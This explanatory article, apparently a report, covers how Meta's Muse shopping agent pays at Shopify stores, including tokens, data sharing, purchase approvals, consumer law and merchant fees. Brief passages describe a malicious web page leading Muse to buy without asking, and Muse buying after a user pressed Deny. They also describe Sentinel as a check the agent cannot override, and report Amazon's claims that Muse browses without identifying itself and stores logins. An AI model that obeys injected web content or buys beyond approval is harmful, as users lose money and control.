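The message contains neither the card number nor the payment token. For a store on Shopify, Shopify's software carries out step 4, so the running brand's staff don't handle the token either. Shopify says the charge goes through Shopify Payments.

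Shopify's instructions for agents end with the completed order, so this description of capture is based on how card payments normally work. A merchant may capture the money immediately or wait until it ships the order. If the running brand found it had no size 9 left, it could release the reservation instead, and the user would see the pending $103.20 charge disappear.

Shopify may charge a different card from the one the user expects. When a personal agent pays on its own, Shopify first tries the card the user last used, then their other valid cards if that one fails. If Muse works the same way, an expired Visa wouldn't stop the shoe order, but the $103.20 might appear on a card the user keeps for something else.

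### What a payment token prevents

Shop Pay has two kinds of payment token. If the shopper confirms the order in a Shop Pay window, Shopify issues a token for that one checkout. The agent's software passes the token to the store, which can redeem it only once, so a thief who copied it after the shoe order couldn't buy anything with it.

A linked account can instead have a reusable payment token, which Shopify designed for agents that buy without the shopper present. The token works only for the company the user authorized and only with a valid access token, so someone who stole the payment token alone couldn't use it. But because it works for many purchases, the user relies more on Meta to protect the connection, and on any budget or approval step to limit what Muse spends.

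Neither kind of token prevents a mistaken order, such as one for the wrong size. A token also wouldn't help if someone took over the user's Muse account, or if a malicious web page tricked Muse into preparing an order. In either case, Muse would use the token for the attacker, who wouldn't need to steal it. Tokens also don't hide the order itself, because the merchant still needs the name, address and items.

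### How Link's two routes compare

Link also keeps the user's real card number away from Muse, whether Muse pays with a saved method or a single-use card. Stripe says the user approves the total in the chat in both cases.

| | Shop Pay | Link, where the business accepts it | Link, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that stores the card | Shopify | Stripe | Stripe |
| What Muse pays with | A Shop Pay token, or the ID of a saved card | The payment method saved in Link | A single-use virtual card |
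| Limit on reuse | One checkout, or the authorized company's purchases | Not specified in Stripe's announcement | The approved purchase |
| Delivery address | Available from the Shop account | Not specified in Stripe's announcement | Not specified in Stripe's announcement |

The single-use card can be used in the most places because its number fits an ordinary payment form. The store, and possibly Muse, can see that number, but it should be unusable after the purchase. If the running brand's records leaked a month later, the user wouldn't need to replace their real card.

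For stores that don't accept Shop Pay, Shopify can similarly create a payment credential from the shopper's wallet, which the store processes like any other payment of that type. This could in principle let Muse use Shop Pay details well beyond Shopify's own stores, though neither Shopify nor Meta has said it will.

A user who trusts both Shop Pay and Link might prefer Shop Pay at a Shopify store for privacy reasons. Shopify hosts the store and learns about the order either way, but if the user pays with Link, Stripe also gets a record of the purchase. However, a reusable Shop Pay token gives Muse broader authority than a card for one purchase, so someone mainly worried about unwanted charges might prefer Link.

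### Who receives what

The table sorts the details in the shoe order by the evidence for each. It assumes that Muse pays with Shop Pay through a linked account.

| Recipient | Documented for Muse | Documented for Shopify's checkout or agent tools in general | Inferred for this order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse, the agent | The user's messages | Name, email address, phone number, default delivery address and past orders. Possibly the card's label, last four digits and expiry date | The shoes, size, price, total and order number |
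| Meta, the company | No details specific to Shop Pay | Customer and order data that Shopify may disclose for certain purposes | A record that Muse placed the order |
| Shopify | The stored payment and delivery details that Muse uses | Contact details, addresses, payment information and the contents of the order | The fact that the order came from Muse |
| The merchant | No details specific to Shop Pay | The items, the buyer's contact details, the delivery address and a means of payment other than the card number | The card's last four digits, but none of the conversation with Muse |
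| The payment processor | No details specific to Shop Pay | The payment, through Shopify Payments | The card number, the amount, the merchant's name and the bank's answer |

Muse and Meta have separate rows because an agent can use data on the user's own cloud computer without passing it to the rest of Meta. The rows for Shopify and the payment processor overlap, since Shopify Payments is Shopify's own service.

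### Whether Muse can see payment methods

Meta says Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods." If "payment methods" means full card numbers, this fits Shopify's documentation well, because an agent can pay with an ID alone.

The statement is harder to reconcile with account linking if taken literally. For a linked account, the store's reply can include the card's brand, last four digits, expiry date, issuing bank and nickname. A nickname such as "Joint account" would reveal a little about the user's finances. Yet according to Shopify's help page, a personal agent can't access payment details such as credit card information. Either the help page describes a different connection, or Shopify doesn't count this card information as payment details.

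Meta could still make its statement literally true by having other software on the user's cloud computer remove the card label from the store's reply before the AI model reads it, and show the label only to the user. Meta describes a similar arrangement for passwords, which stay in secure storage where Muse can use them without seeing them. Shopify could also withhold the label. Shopify's *Authorization scopes* describes an older version of the company's wallet tools, which had separate permissions for the delivery address, a card summary, a payment token and the encrypted card number.

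Card details are harder to keep from the model in browser mode, where Kaziukėnas's findings describe Muse typing them into the store's form. Keeping them from the model would require other software to insert the number and hide it in any page image sent to the model. The store's confirmation page or email might also mention, for example, a Visa ending in 4821. That would give Muse some information about the payment method, but the leak would be small because nobody can charge a card with only its last four digits.

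Muse needs to see most of the purchase data, which Meta's statement about payment methods doesn't cover. To choose a pair of shoes, for example, it must know the item, size and price, and it may need the address to check the delivery date. For many people, this information is more sensitive than a card number, which a bank can replace in a few days. An address shows where someone lives, and an order for medicine may reveal an illness.

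### What Shopify may disclose to Meta

Merchants sell through outside AI services using a Shopify feature called Agentic Storefronts. Section 7 of Shopify's *Agentic Storefronts Supplemental Terms of Service* (2026) allows Shopify to give the company behind such a service data about customers and their orders, including personal information. It names four purposes:

- starting, processing or completing a purchase
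- showing the customer updates about the order
- preventing fraud and abuse
- complying with the law

For the shoe order, Shopify might tell Meta that the payment succeeded and later that the parcel had shipped. Muse would need this information to update its user, so Shopify has to share some information for the agent to be useful.

However, Shopify may disclose data for any other use that the merchant has authorized or the user has requested. A merchant can authorize a use by accepting the AI service's own terms. Meta's terms are an addendum to the Meta Seller Agreement, which applies to merchants automatically while they have Meta's channel enabled. The running brand could therefore authorize a use of its customer's data without the customer noticing. What it can authorize depends on the addendum as well as on section 7.

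Section 7 doesn't restrict what Meta does with information it collects directly from users, such as the request for size 9 shoes by Friday. Meta's own terms cover that information. A shipping update in the same conversation doesn't count as information collected directly from users, because it comes from Shopify.

Shopify last updated these terms in July 2026, two months before Muse launched, and they don't mention Muse by name. They probably apply to Muse if Shopify treats it as part of the Meta channel.

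### Meta's advertising promise

Meta says Muse doesn't share users' conversations, or the data on the cloud computer that runs their agent, with Meta's ad systems. If so, asking Muse for running shoes shouldn't by itself lead to ads for running shoes on Instagram.

The promise doesn't specify what happens to order data that reaches Meta in other ways. For example, Shopify might send a shipping update to Meta's servers before it reaches the user's agent. The wording allows Meta to treat that update either as part of the user's protected data or as business data it received from Shopify.

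The merchant could also tell Meta about the sale. Meta's *Shop with external businesses by connecting your accounts to Facebook or Instagram* describes a feature that lets people who shop from ads connect their account with a business. Meta may then use what that business reports about their activity, including purchases in physical stores, to show them more relevant ads, even if their usual settings would prevent it. The feature is separate from Muse and isn't evidence that Meta treats Muse orders this way. But if the running brand reported the shoe sale to Meta for advertising, the promise about conversations and agent data wouldn't clearly cover that report.

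Meta also doesn't fully explain how it uses data for purposes other than advertising. It lets people opt out of having their interactions used to train its AI models, which implies that it uses them by default. It doesn't say whether past purchases could affect which products Muse recommends, or whether it would count a paid recommendation as advertising.

Shopify's consumer terms might provide some of the missing protection. They allow agents to use data from Shopify's consumer services only to automate what the user could reasonably do by hand, and never to train AI models. A strict reading would also rule out ad targeting. Meta would have to keep Shop Pay data out of its default training, unless Shopify has agreed to different terms for Muse.

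In September, Meta also announced Muse Confidential VM, a version planned for later in 2026. It would encrypt the user's data and conversations with a key that only the user holds, so Meta couldn't read them. For data on that computer, users would no longer have to rely on Meta's promise alone. Shopify and the running brand would still have their own records of the order, and the encryption wouldn't stop them from sharing those records with Meta.

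## What the user approves, and who bears the cost of a wrong order

Muse presents a proposed purchase and waits for the user's answer. This approval request is the main safeguard against an order for the wrong shoes, which a payment token does nothing to prevent. If the user approves a wrong order anyway, the merchant's return policy and US payment law largely determine who pays for it.

### Muse asks before every purchase

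Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), lists purchases among the sensitive actions that Muse checks with the user before taking. On October 1, Kitson reported that Muse would soon complete purchases "independently" at Shopify stores, which a reader could easily misread as spending money without asking.

Meta was more specific when it launched Muse in the UK in November. According to GeekRadar, Meta requires the user to approve every purchase individually, even if they have connected the store or saved a payment method. Neither statement makes an exception for Shop Pay.

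"Independently" describes the work before and after the user's decision fairly well, since Muse finds the shoes, fills in the order and submits it. Muse's rule is also stricter than Shopify's rule for other personal agents, which lets users authorize them to pay within a budget. With a $150 budget, such an agent could place the $103.20 order before its user saw it.

### What the request shows

The total is the best-documented part of the request. Stripe says Link requests include it, and Shop Pay requests presumably do too. A useful request for the shoe order would also include several other details, which Muse should have by then.

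| Detail | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Running shoes, black, size 9 | Muse picked another size or color |
| The merchant's name | The user doesn't want to buy from this store |
| $90 + $6 + $7.20 = $103.20 | Shipping or tax is higher than the user expected |
| The delivery address | Muse used an old address |
| Arrival by Friday | The shoes would come too late |
| Visa ending in 4821 | The charge would go to the wrong card |

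GeekRadar recommends checking the item, the seller and the promised arrival date at this point, while a correction still only means editing a basket.

### Why the request is separate from the conversation

*How We Designed Muse*, by Mona Sarantakos with Christine Awad, explains why Meta's designers made the approval request a card with buttons. According to the summary in PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, they decided that conversation alone was not good enough for approvals.

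Approval given in conversation can be ambiguous. If Muse describes a pair of shoes and the user replies "nice, those look great," the user may be giving permission to buy them or just admiring them. The model could also leave out the shipping cost, or describe the order wrongly because of misleading text on a web page. A card with fixed fields and buttons avoids this ambiguity and reduces the other two problems, though it helps less if the model fills in the fields.

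Muse sends an approval card only before actions that are hard to undo. Ordinary browsing goes ahead by default. The reason given in the design paper is banner blindness, the habit of ignoring messages that appear too often. Muse might visit ten stores and fill three baskets before it chooses a pair of shoes. If it asked each time, the user might be pressing Allow without reading by the time it asked about the purchase. Meta executives made the same point to Axios.

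Techlicious cites Anthropic's figure that users approved 93% of permission requests from its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic says this leads to "approval fatigue." The figure doesn't prove fatigue, because users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were reasonable. Purchases are rarer than coding steps and involve a visible sum of money, so people probably read purchase requests more carefully. Someone who lets Muse do the weekly shopping might still stop reading them after a few months.

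### How Sentinel enforces the approval

A rule that Muse must ask for approval would be weak if it depended on Muse alone, so Muse works inside an isolated part of Muse Secure VM, the user's own computer in Meta's cloud. Sentinel runs on the same computer but outside that part. According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), everything Muse sends to the outside world goes through Sentinel, which Muse can't override.

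SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) explains that Sentinel checks for an existing policy that authorizes the action and asks the user if it finds none. It can also block the action. Axios reported that a permission can cover a service, a period of time, or a single transaction. Meta's promise of a separate approval for each purchase implies that permission to buy covers only one transaction.

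Muse would prepare the shoe order, Sentinel would hold it, and the order would reach the store only after the user pressed Allow. This sequence is inferred, and it may differ if Meta's own servers send Shop Pay orders. Sentinel can establish that the user approved a purchase, but it can't be expected to catch a poor choice, such as shoes in the wrong size.

Meta's employees ran into security problems while using Muse before launch. Meta says it hardened the system against the problems that they and outside researchers found. Sheasha still expects Muse to make mistakes, but thinks these protections will make them fewer and less damaging. Meta also offers outsiders up to $300,000 for reporting flaws.

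### Four orders that go wrong

Suppose first that Muse selects size 8 instead of size 9. Both cost $90, so the total is $103.20 either way, and a user who looks only at the total won't notice the mistake. GeekRadar uses almost the same example. If the card states the size, a user who reads it will catch the mistake. But even an accurate card might mislead a US user who asked for a men's 9 if a British store lists a UK 9, which is roughly a US men's 10.

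An unsuitable seller, such as one that sells counterfeits or refuses returns, is harder to catch. The card would show an unfamiliar name, but so would the card for a good small running brand. To check, the user would have to open the store's website or ask Muse why it chose that store before pressing Allow. Many people won't do this, since they asked Muse to search to avoid that work.

In the third case, the user approves $103.20, but only express shipping is available when Muse submits the order, which raises the total to $112.20. A Shop Pay window would catch the mismatch, but with a linked account Muse may have to catch it itself.

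Shopify's new tools let a browser agent change the address or shipping option, apply a discount code and then place the order once the shopper agrees, according to News Wire's *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (2026). The shopper's agreement should come after the last of these changes. Ideally, Muse would ask again if the total rose. It could reasonably skip this if the total fell, for example to $92.40 after a $10 discount code.

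Finally, the user may find a $103.20 charge and say they never approved it. They may have forgotten, a child may have pressed Allow on an unlocked phone, someone may have taken over the account, or Muse or Sentinel may have failed. An approval step can't catch a purchase that bypassed it, but it does leave evidence. Meta says Muse keeps a complete audit trail of what it has done and plans to do, and users can also see the permissions they have approved. If the trail contains no approval for the shoes, that supports the user's claim. A recorded approval shows that someone pressed Allow, but not necessarily that it was the user.

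### How well agents choose products

The request shows the pair Muse chose but not the ones it passed over, so the user also depends on the quality of the search. Two experiments from 2025 tested how AI agents choose.

Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store and had AI models shop in it, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers randomly varied each product's position on the page and features such as its price, rating and labels to measure the effect of each. All of the models favored products in the top row, although position was unrelated to quality, and different models preferred different columns. They preferred lower prices and higher ratings, but to very different degrees. Small changes to a product's description could also increase its sales substantially.

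*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal et al., 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer. As a result, responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

Neither experiment tested Muse, and newer models have overtaken the ones they used. Shopify Catalog also returns structured data instead of a page with rows and columns, so the numbers don't apply to Muse. Muse might still make the same type of mistake by favoring whatever comes first, because a catalog search also returns its results in some order. A user who cares about the choice can ask for a shortlist of three pairs before letting Muse prepare an order.

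### Whether shoppers want to delegate

Many people are reluctant to let an agent buy for them. In a *Vogue Business* survey cited in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026, *Fortune*), 31% of respondents said they would outsource shopping to an AI agent, even one that understood their taste and purchase history. Only 24% trusted chatbots' recommendations and summaries, and 72% said they would not share their card details.

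Most respondents had never shopped for clothes or cosmetics with AI, so many were judging something they hadn't tried. People who answer a fashion publication's survey may also differ from shoppers in general, and someone who enjoys choosing a coat may be happy to leave printer paper to an AI. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many people would use Muse for running shoes.

Shop Pay and Link address the concern about card details reasonably well, because Muse can pay without the card number. They do less for people who don't trust the recommendations. Some respondents also worried that automatic purchases would make them lose control of their spending. Separate approvals should help with that, as long as people read them.

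### Canceling, returning and getting a refund

Once the running brand has accepted the order, the user has to deal with the brand, which is the seller of record. Paying with Shop Pay doesn't make Shopify or Meta responsible for the shoes. If the brand hasn't shipped them yet, it may agree to cancel. Otherwise, the user has to return them under the brand's policy. Muse could email the brand, but only with permission.

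US federal law doesn't give online shoppers a general right to return something because they chose badly. The Federal Trade Commission's three-day "cooling-off" rule covers certain sales made at people's homes or at temporary locations and excludes purchases made entirely online. State laws vary, and some require stores to disclose their refund policies.

Late orders get more protection. Under the commission's rule on internet, mail and telephone orders, a merchant must have a reasonable basis for expecting to ship within the time it states, or within 30 days if it states none. If it can't ship in time, it must either ask the customer to agree to the delay or cancel the order and refund the money. The rule covers shipping, not arrival, so it might not help if the brand shipped on time but the carrier delivered after Friday.

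A wrong size can cost money even at a store that accepts returns. Suppose the running brand refunds the $90 price and $7.20 tax, keeps the $6 shipping charge, and deducts $8 for a return label. The user gets back $89.20 of the $103.20 they paid, a loss of $14. If the brand doesn't accept returns, the user has spent the full $103.20 on shoes that don't fit.

In its launch announcement, Meta doesn't promise to compensate users for Muse's mistakes. Meta revised Muse's terms of use in talks with the UK competition regulator before launching there, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). The regulator didn't detail the changed clauses, so it is unclear whether any concern mistaken purchases.

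### Disputing the charge

A user who can't resolve a problem with the merchant can dispute the charge with the bank that issued the card. For credit cards, the main federal rule, Regulation Z, lets cardholders dispute billing errors, including unauthorized charges and goods that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. The cardholder must write to the issuer within 60 days after it sends the first statement showing the charge. The issuer must then resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and within 90 days at most. The cardholder can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

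This helps only with some wrong orders. If Muse ordered size 9 and the running brand sent size 8, the brand didn't deliver what it agreed to, and the user has a good case. If Muse ordered size 8 by mistake and size 8 arrived, the brand filled the order correctly, so the user probably has no billing error to dispute, even though the shoes don't fit.

Regulation Z caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use at $50. According to its official commentary, the cardholder owes nothing if someone else makes an unauthorized online order using only the card number and other information printed on the card.

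Regulation E, which covers debit cards, protects users less. Someone whose card is lost or stolen is liable for at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of finding out, and up to $500 if they take longer. If they don't report an unauthorized payment within 60 days of the statement that shows it, they can be liable for all later payments that a prompt report would have prevented. Many banks promise better terms than the law requires, but a Shop Pay user with both kinds of card would generally be safer letting Muse use the credit card.

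### When an authorized agent makes an unauthorized purchase

These protections depend on whether the purchase was unauthorized. Regulation Z defines unauthorized use as use by a person other than the cardholder who has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority," and that brings the cardholder no benefit. The definition was written with people such as thieves and relatives in mind, not software that a cardholder had connected to a wallet and told to shop.

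| What happened | Was the purchase unauthorized? |
|---|---|
| The user pressed Allow without noticing the wrong size | Almost certainly not |
| A thief took over the user's account and sent the shoes elsewhere | Probably |
| Muse bought the shoes after the user pressed Deny | Unsettled |
| A malicious web page led Muse to buy without asking | Unsettled |

In the last two cases, the user could argue that Muse had authority only to search and to ask. The bank could reply that the user had connected Muse to Shop Pay, so the merchant reasonably believed that Muse was authorized to buy. This argument relies on apparent authority, which depends on how the situation looked to the other party. Regulation Z's commentary leaves the question of authority to state and other law. A user who kept the shoes would also have a weaker claim, because they would have benefited from the order.

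The debit card rule could be worse for the user. Under Regulation E's commentary, a consumer who gives someone a card and permission to use it is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. A bank might compare Muse to a family member who borrowed the card and overspent. The user could object that they never gave Muse the card, only a connection that required approval for each purchase.

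Contract law tends to hold users to what their software does. The federal E-SIGN Act allows an electronic agent to form a contract if its action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, is similar, and its official commentary treats such a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The commentary dates from 1999, when such software followed fixed rules. A court might rule differently if a model misreads its instructions, but the running brand would have a strong argument for keeping its $103.20.

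The payment industry is working on better evidence of what a shopper authorized. Forkast lists competing schemes from Visa, Mastercard and American Express, and a working group launched in April 2026 by the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards. A reliable record that the user approved size 9 for $103.20 could settle many disputes about the facts, but not who should pay when the record shows that Muse exceeded its instructions.

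### Link's purchase protections

Muse users who pay with Link may get help when they have little legal protection. Meta says Muse is the first AI agent covered by Link's purchase protections. On eligible purchases, these include free coverage for damaged or lost items, price drops and no-fee returns, plus a return guarantee.

Link's help page gives the limits below, according to PPC Land. A company called Cover Genius decides whether a claim is eligible.

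| Protection | Limit per claim | Possible use for the shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Damage, loss and theft | £500 | The parcel disappears |
| No-fee returns | £250 | The store charges $8 for a return label |
| Price protection | £500 | The price falls to $75 a week later |
| Refund guarantee | £1,000 | The store refuses to take the shoes back |

The limits may not apply to Muse users in the US. PPC Land notes that they are in pounds, although Muse launched in the US, and that the page had a notice that the feature was unavailable in the reader's region. Meta also refers to a "return guarantee," while the term on the page is "refund guarantee."

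Meta's launch announcement lists Shop Pay only as another way to pay and mentions no equivalent to Link's protections. A Shop Pay user therefore has the merchant's policy, the legal rights described above and any card benefits. If the shoes might not fit and the store charges for returns, Link could be cheaper, provided its protections cover the order.

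## What Shopify merchants control, receive and pay

The running brand may never have decided to sell through Muse, because Shopify enrolls eligible stores automatically. In *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel*, Manic (2026) reported that one default setting shared those stores' products with Meta on the day Muse launched.

### Two separate choices

A merchant can choose whether its products appear in Muse through Shopify Catalog, and whether shoppers can buy them there without visiting its website. Both settings are in the merchant's Shopify administration page, under "Sales channels" and then "Agentic."

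An option called "Allow Shopify to manage for me" is on by default. According to Vaizle, it activates every supported channel, along with direct checkout where that applies. A merchant who wants to choose has to turn the option off and set each channel separately.

| Catalog access | Direct checkout | Effect on the $90 shoes |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | Muse can find them in the catalog, and the user can buy them without visiting the store's website |
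| On | Off | Muse can find them, but the user goes to the store's website to buy |
| Off | Off | Muse can't find them in the catalog, but may still come across them on the web |

The last row is an inference from Muse's ability to browse, which also makes the second row less certain. Shopify describes a person who follows a link and pays, but Muse can operate a browser, so it might open the link, fill in the form and ask its user for approval as usual. A merchant that turns off direct checkout therefore keeps its own checkout page but may still receive orders from an agent unless it blocks agents.

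Meta's channel is on by default, and Meta's seller terms apply while it is on. Shopify is not a party to those terms and accepts no liability for them. Merchants are responsible for switching off any channel they don't want.

Merchants give Shopify a license to use their product photos and descriptions, which Shopify can pass on to the companies that run the channels. That license, including any rights already passed on, continues after the merchant leaves. The running brand could stop selling through Meta and still have no right under Shopify's terms to make Meta delete its photos.

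Automatic enrollment is easier to defend for the catalog than for direct checkout. A brand's products and prices are already public, and many owners of small shops would never find the setting to turn it on. Direct checkout changes how customers buy and what the brand learns about them, so the case for asking merchants first is stronger.

### Which stores and products qualify

Lütke promised agentic checkout on "all Shopify stores," but Shopify's published rules are narrower. Shopify can decide at its sole discretion whether a store may use Agentic Storefronts or any channel within it. According to Klaviyo, which makes marketing software for online stores, a brand also needs:

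- products that are eligible for Shopify Catalog
- complete and visible terms of service, privacy policy, and return and refund policies
- a checkout that customers can use without creating an account

The last condition makes sense for agents, since a shopper who has just discovered the running brand through Muse won't have an account with it.

Direct checkout on Meta has further limits. The merchant must sell to the US, and Vaizle listed four kinds of product that Shopify didn't support there as of September 9:

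| Unsupported product | Example from a running store |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Energy gels that arrive every month |
| Bundles | Shoes and socks sold as a set |
| Customizable products | Shoes with the runner's name on the heel |
| Products only for businesses | Wholesale cartons for other shops |

The plain $90 pair is none of these, so the brand could sell it through direct checkout and still have to send customers to its website for the sock bundle.

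These rules predate Lütke's announcement by twelve days, and Shopify may have relaxed some of them since. Lütke may also have meant more than direct checkout. If Muse can use Shop Pay on a store's ordinary website, it could in principle buy a bundle or subscription there, and "all Shopify stores" would be more accurate. If he meant direct checkout under the September rules, the phrase can only mean all eligible stores and products.

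### What the merchant remains responsible for

Under section 4 of Shopify's terms for Agentic Storefronts, the transaction goes through the merchant's Shopify store and the merchant remains the seller of record. The running brand must therefore deliver the shoes, answer complaints and handle returns, as it would for an order from its website.

If Muse told a user that a brand's shoes were waterproof, although the brand had never said so, the user would probably complain to the brand when the shoes let in water. Shopify excludes liability for what a channel does, so the brand would have to bear the cost of the return or try to recover it from Meta.

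The merchant keeps these responsibilities but gives up some control over the checkout. A channel can restyle Shopify's checkout to match its own interface and override the merchant's branding. Shopify warns that several other features may also differ from those on the merchant's website.

| Feature that may not carry over | Possible effect on the running brand |
|---|---|
| Extra blocks in the checkout | Customers don't see a notice that the shoes run small |
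| Customized shipping and delivery options | Customers can't choose a delivery day |
| Marketing opt-in | The brand can't invite customers to join its newsletter |
| Abandoned checkouts | The brand can't remind people who left before paying |
| Payment methods, gateways and wallets | Customers can't use a wallet that the website accepts |

The first of these could matter a lot for shoes. If the brand relies on a checkout notice to stop people from ordering the wrong size, it should also put the warning in the product description, which Muse can read.

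According to Klaviyo, however, the merchant's shipping, discount, basket and validation functions run as usual in these checkouts. Both accounts may be true. Rules that run on Shopify's servers, such as a ban on shipping to a certain state, could apply in any interface, while a calendar for choosing a delivery day works only if the interface can display it. But Shopify's contract doesn't guarantee that custom shipping options will carry over, and it makes the merchant responsible for switching off a channel that lacks something the business needs.

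Merchants keep control of their prices. Hutchinson reported that the Shopify deal would let Muse negotiate prices for users, but Shopify's terms for Agentic Storefronts don't require merchants to bargain, so a merchant could refuse if Muse asked for a lower price.

### How the order appears, and why browser tracking fails

A direct checkout order appears in the merchant's Shopify admin alongside its other orders, with Meta named as the source. The merchant can pack the order as usual, without logging in to any Meta service.

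The merchant's website analytics will show much less. Google Analytics and similar tools rely on small pieces of code, often called pixels, that run in the shopper's browser when a store page loads. In a direct checkout the shopper never loads a store page, so the code never runs. Instead, according to Vaizle, Shopify's server sends a message to another server when a checkout starts and again when it completes. A merchant who looks only at Google Analytics could conclude that no sales came through Muse.

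Shopify's own reports include sales, orders, visits to the online store and the conversion rate, which is the share of visits that end in a purchase. They combine sales from direct checkout with sales from shoppers who followed a link, so a merchant could easily miscalculate the website's conversion rate. Suppose Meta sends 100 visitors to the running brand's website and three of them buy, while another seven people buy through direct checkout. The website's conversion rate for those visitors is 3%, but dividing all ten orders by the 100 visits would give 10%.

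Shopify has promised merchants "full AI channel attribution" for these orders, but that probably doesn't cover every purchase Muse makes. If Muse used its browser and a single-use Link card, the store might record an ordinary website order from an unknown customer. Orders attributed to Meta may also come from other Meta products, so the label alone doesn't prove that Muse placed them.

Merchants get some information that a normal web store wouldn't provide. According to Shopify's *A new home for Agentic Storefronts in your admin*, they can see which searches their products rank for and get suggestions for improving their product data. A shoe brand that appears for "trail shoes" but not for "wide running shoes" might add the width to its product description. The rankings are only a rough guide to what Muse shows, because Meta can reorder the results.

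### What the merchant pays

Shopify charges its standard payment processing fee on direct checkout orders and, as of September 2026, no additional selling fee for Meta. Website Builder Expert's *Will You Maximize Your Shopify Sales With Agentic Commerce?* gives 2.9% plus 30 cents as the typical starting card rate on Shopify's Agentic plan, which is for merchants whose websites run on other software. That rate is also a reasonable estimate for a small US store on Shopify.

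The fee applies to the whole charge, including shipping and tax:

0.029 × $103.20 + $0.30 = $3.29

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| The user pays | $103.20 |
| Payment processing | −$3.29 |
| Additional Shopify fee for selling through Meta | $0.00 |
| The running brand receives | $99.91 |
| Sales tax owed to the state | −$7.20 |
| Shipping, if the carrier charges $6 | −$6.00 |
| Left for the shoes and all other costs | $86.71 |

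A merchant with a lower rate would keep slightly more. At 2.5% plus 30 cents, for example, the fee would be $2.88. Shopify may itself send the sales tax to the state, but it is not obliged to, and it can recover unpaid tax and penalties from the merchant.

Refunds also cost the merchant money, because Shopify keeps the processing fee. If Muse picked the wrong size and the brand chose to refund the full $103.20, the brand would lose the $3.29 fee and the $6 it paid the carrier, even though it had sent what Muse ordered.

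Shopify's terms also allow it to start charging a fee for sales through a particular channel, on top of the merchant's subscription and processing fees. A hypothetical 4% fee on the shoe order would be $4.13, more than doubling what the brand pays Shopify for that order. Shopify would list the fee on the merchant's administration page and would refund this fee if the order were canceled or refunded. It may offer a free or discounted trial first, but a merchant who leaves after the trial and later returns doesn't get another.

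It is less clear whether Meta will want a share. Wang mentioned earning money from commerce but didn't say who would pay or how much. Meta could charge merchants directly, or charge Shopify, which might pass on the cost as a channel fee. It could also sell better positions in Muse's recommendations, in which case merchants might have to pay for placement to make a sale, even if they owed no commission.

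Shopify's shares rose 8% after the Shop Pay announcement (Holloway, 2026, *Shopify shares jump 8% as Meta's Muse AI agent adds Shop Pay*), so investors seem to have expected the company to benefit. That doesn't mean merchants will benefit, since a new fee on their sales could be good for Shopify's investors.

### Whether joining is worthwhile

The main attraction for merchants is access to new customers. More than 10 million people had set up Muse by October, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that shopping is its most common use (Herrera, 2026, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*). Someone who asks Muse for size 9 running shoes by Friday is also closer to buying than someone who scrolls past an ad.

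Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that shopping agents could account for $190 billion to $385 billion of US online spending by 2030, or 10% to 20% of the total. In a National Retail Federation survey from November 2026, roughly half of holiday shoppers planned to use AI in some way to help them buy, which includes asking a chatbot for gift ideas. Neither figure measures how many orders Muse places at Shopify stores. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October that few customers were buying through outside agents. He has an interest in that being true, but Amazon is also in a good position to know.

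How much a merchant benefits depends largely on how many of these sales it would not have made otherwise. If a Muse user would otherwise never have heard of the running brand, the brand gains a sale for a $3.29 fee. If a regular customer asks Muse to reorder the same shoes, the brand pays the same fee it would have paid anyway and may lose the chance to show that customer its new jacket. Shopify counts both as sales from Meta in its reports.

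Merchants should see fewer failed purchases with direct checkout than with an agent that fills in web forms, because the store receives a structured order.

However, a merchant also becomes dependent on how Muse ranks products. The brand might lose sales because Meta changed the ranking, even if its shoes had improved. The mock store experiment by Allouah and colleagues gives some reason for concern. A merchant might gain by rewording its product descriptions to suit the models, but would have to keep adjusting them as the models changed.

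Ehsan (2026), in *Shopify Merchants Could Get AI Orders Without Shoppers Visiting Their Websites*, wrote that whether Shopify's position brings a windfall or slowly erodes merchants' power depends on undisclosed terms. That still seems right for fees and ranking, but Shopify's published terms already set out merchants' loss of control over the checkout.

Shopify or the company that runs a channel can also end the service at any time without notice. In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. It said the first version hadn't been as flexible as it wanted, and let merchants use their own checkouts instead. Merchants could still reach ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI's *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT* refers merchants to Shopify for help with making their products discoverable and managing their storefronts.

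Leaving both settings on is probably sensible for a small brand with simple products while Shopify charges nothing extra. A merchant that depends on a custom checkout could keep catalog access and turn direct checkout off. For either merchant, relying on Muse as the main source of sales would be risky because Meta or Shopify could easily change the terms.

### Amazon's refusal

Amazon, by contrast, began blocking Muse from its store on the evening of Sunday, September 20, the day before Lütke's announcement (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Users who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorized AI agent was violating the store's conditions of use.

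Amazon first asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson argued that apps that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions on whether to take part. Hendrickson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which have the same obligation to restaurants.

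Amazon also made more specific complaints:

- Meta never told Amazon that Muse would access its store.
- Muse doesn't identify itself as an agent while it browses.
- Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details.
- Muse can view customers' account pages and past orders.
- Muse bypasses Amazon's personalized pages, so customers may see products that ignore their shopping history.

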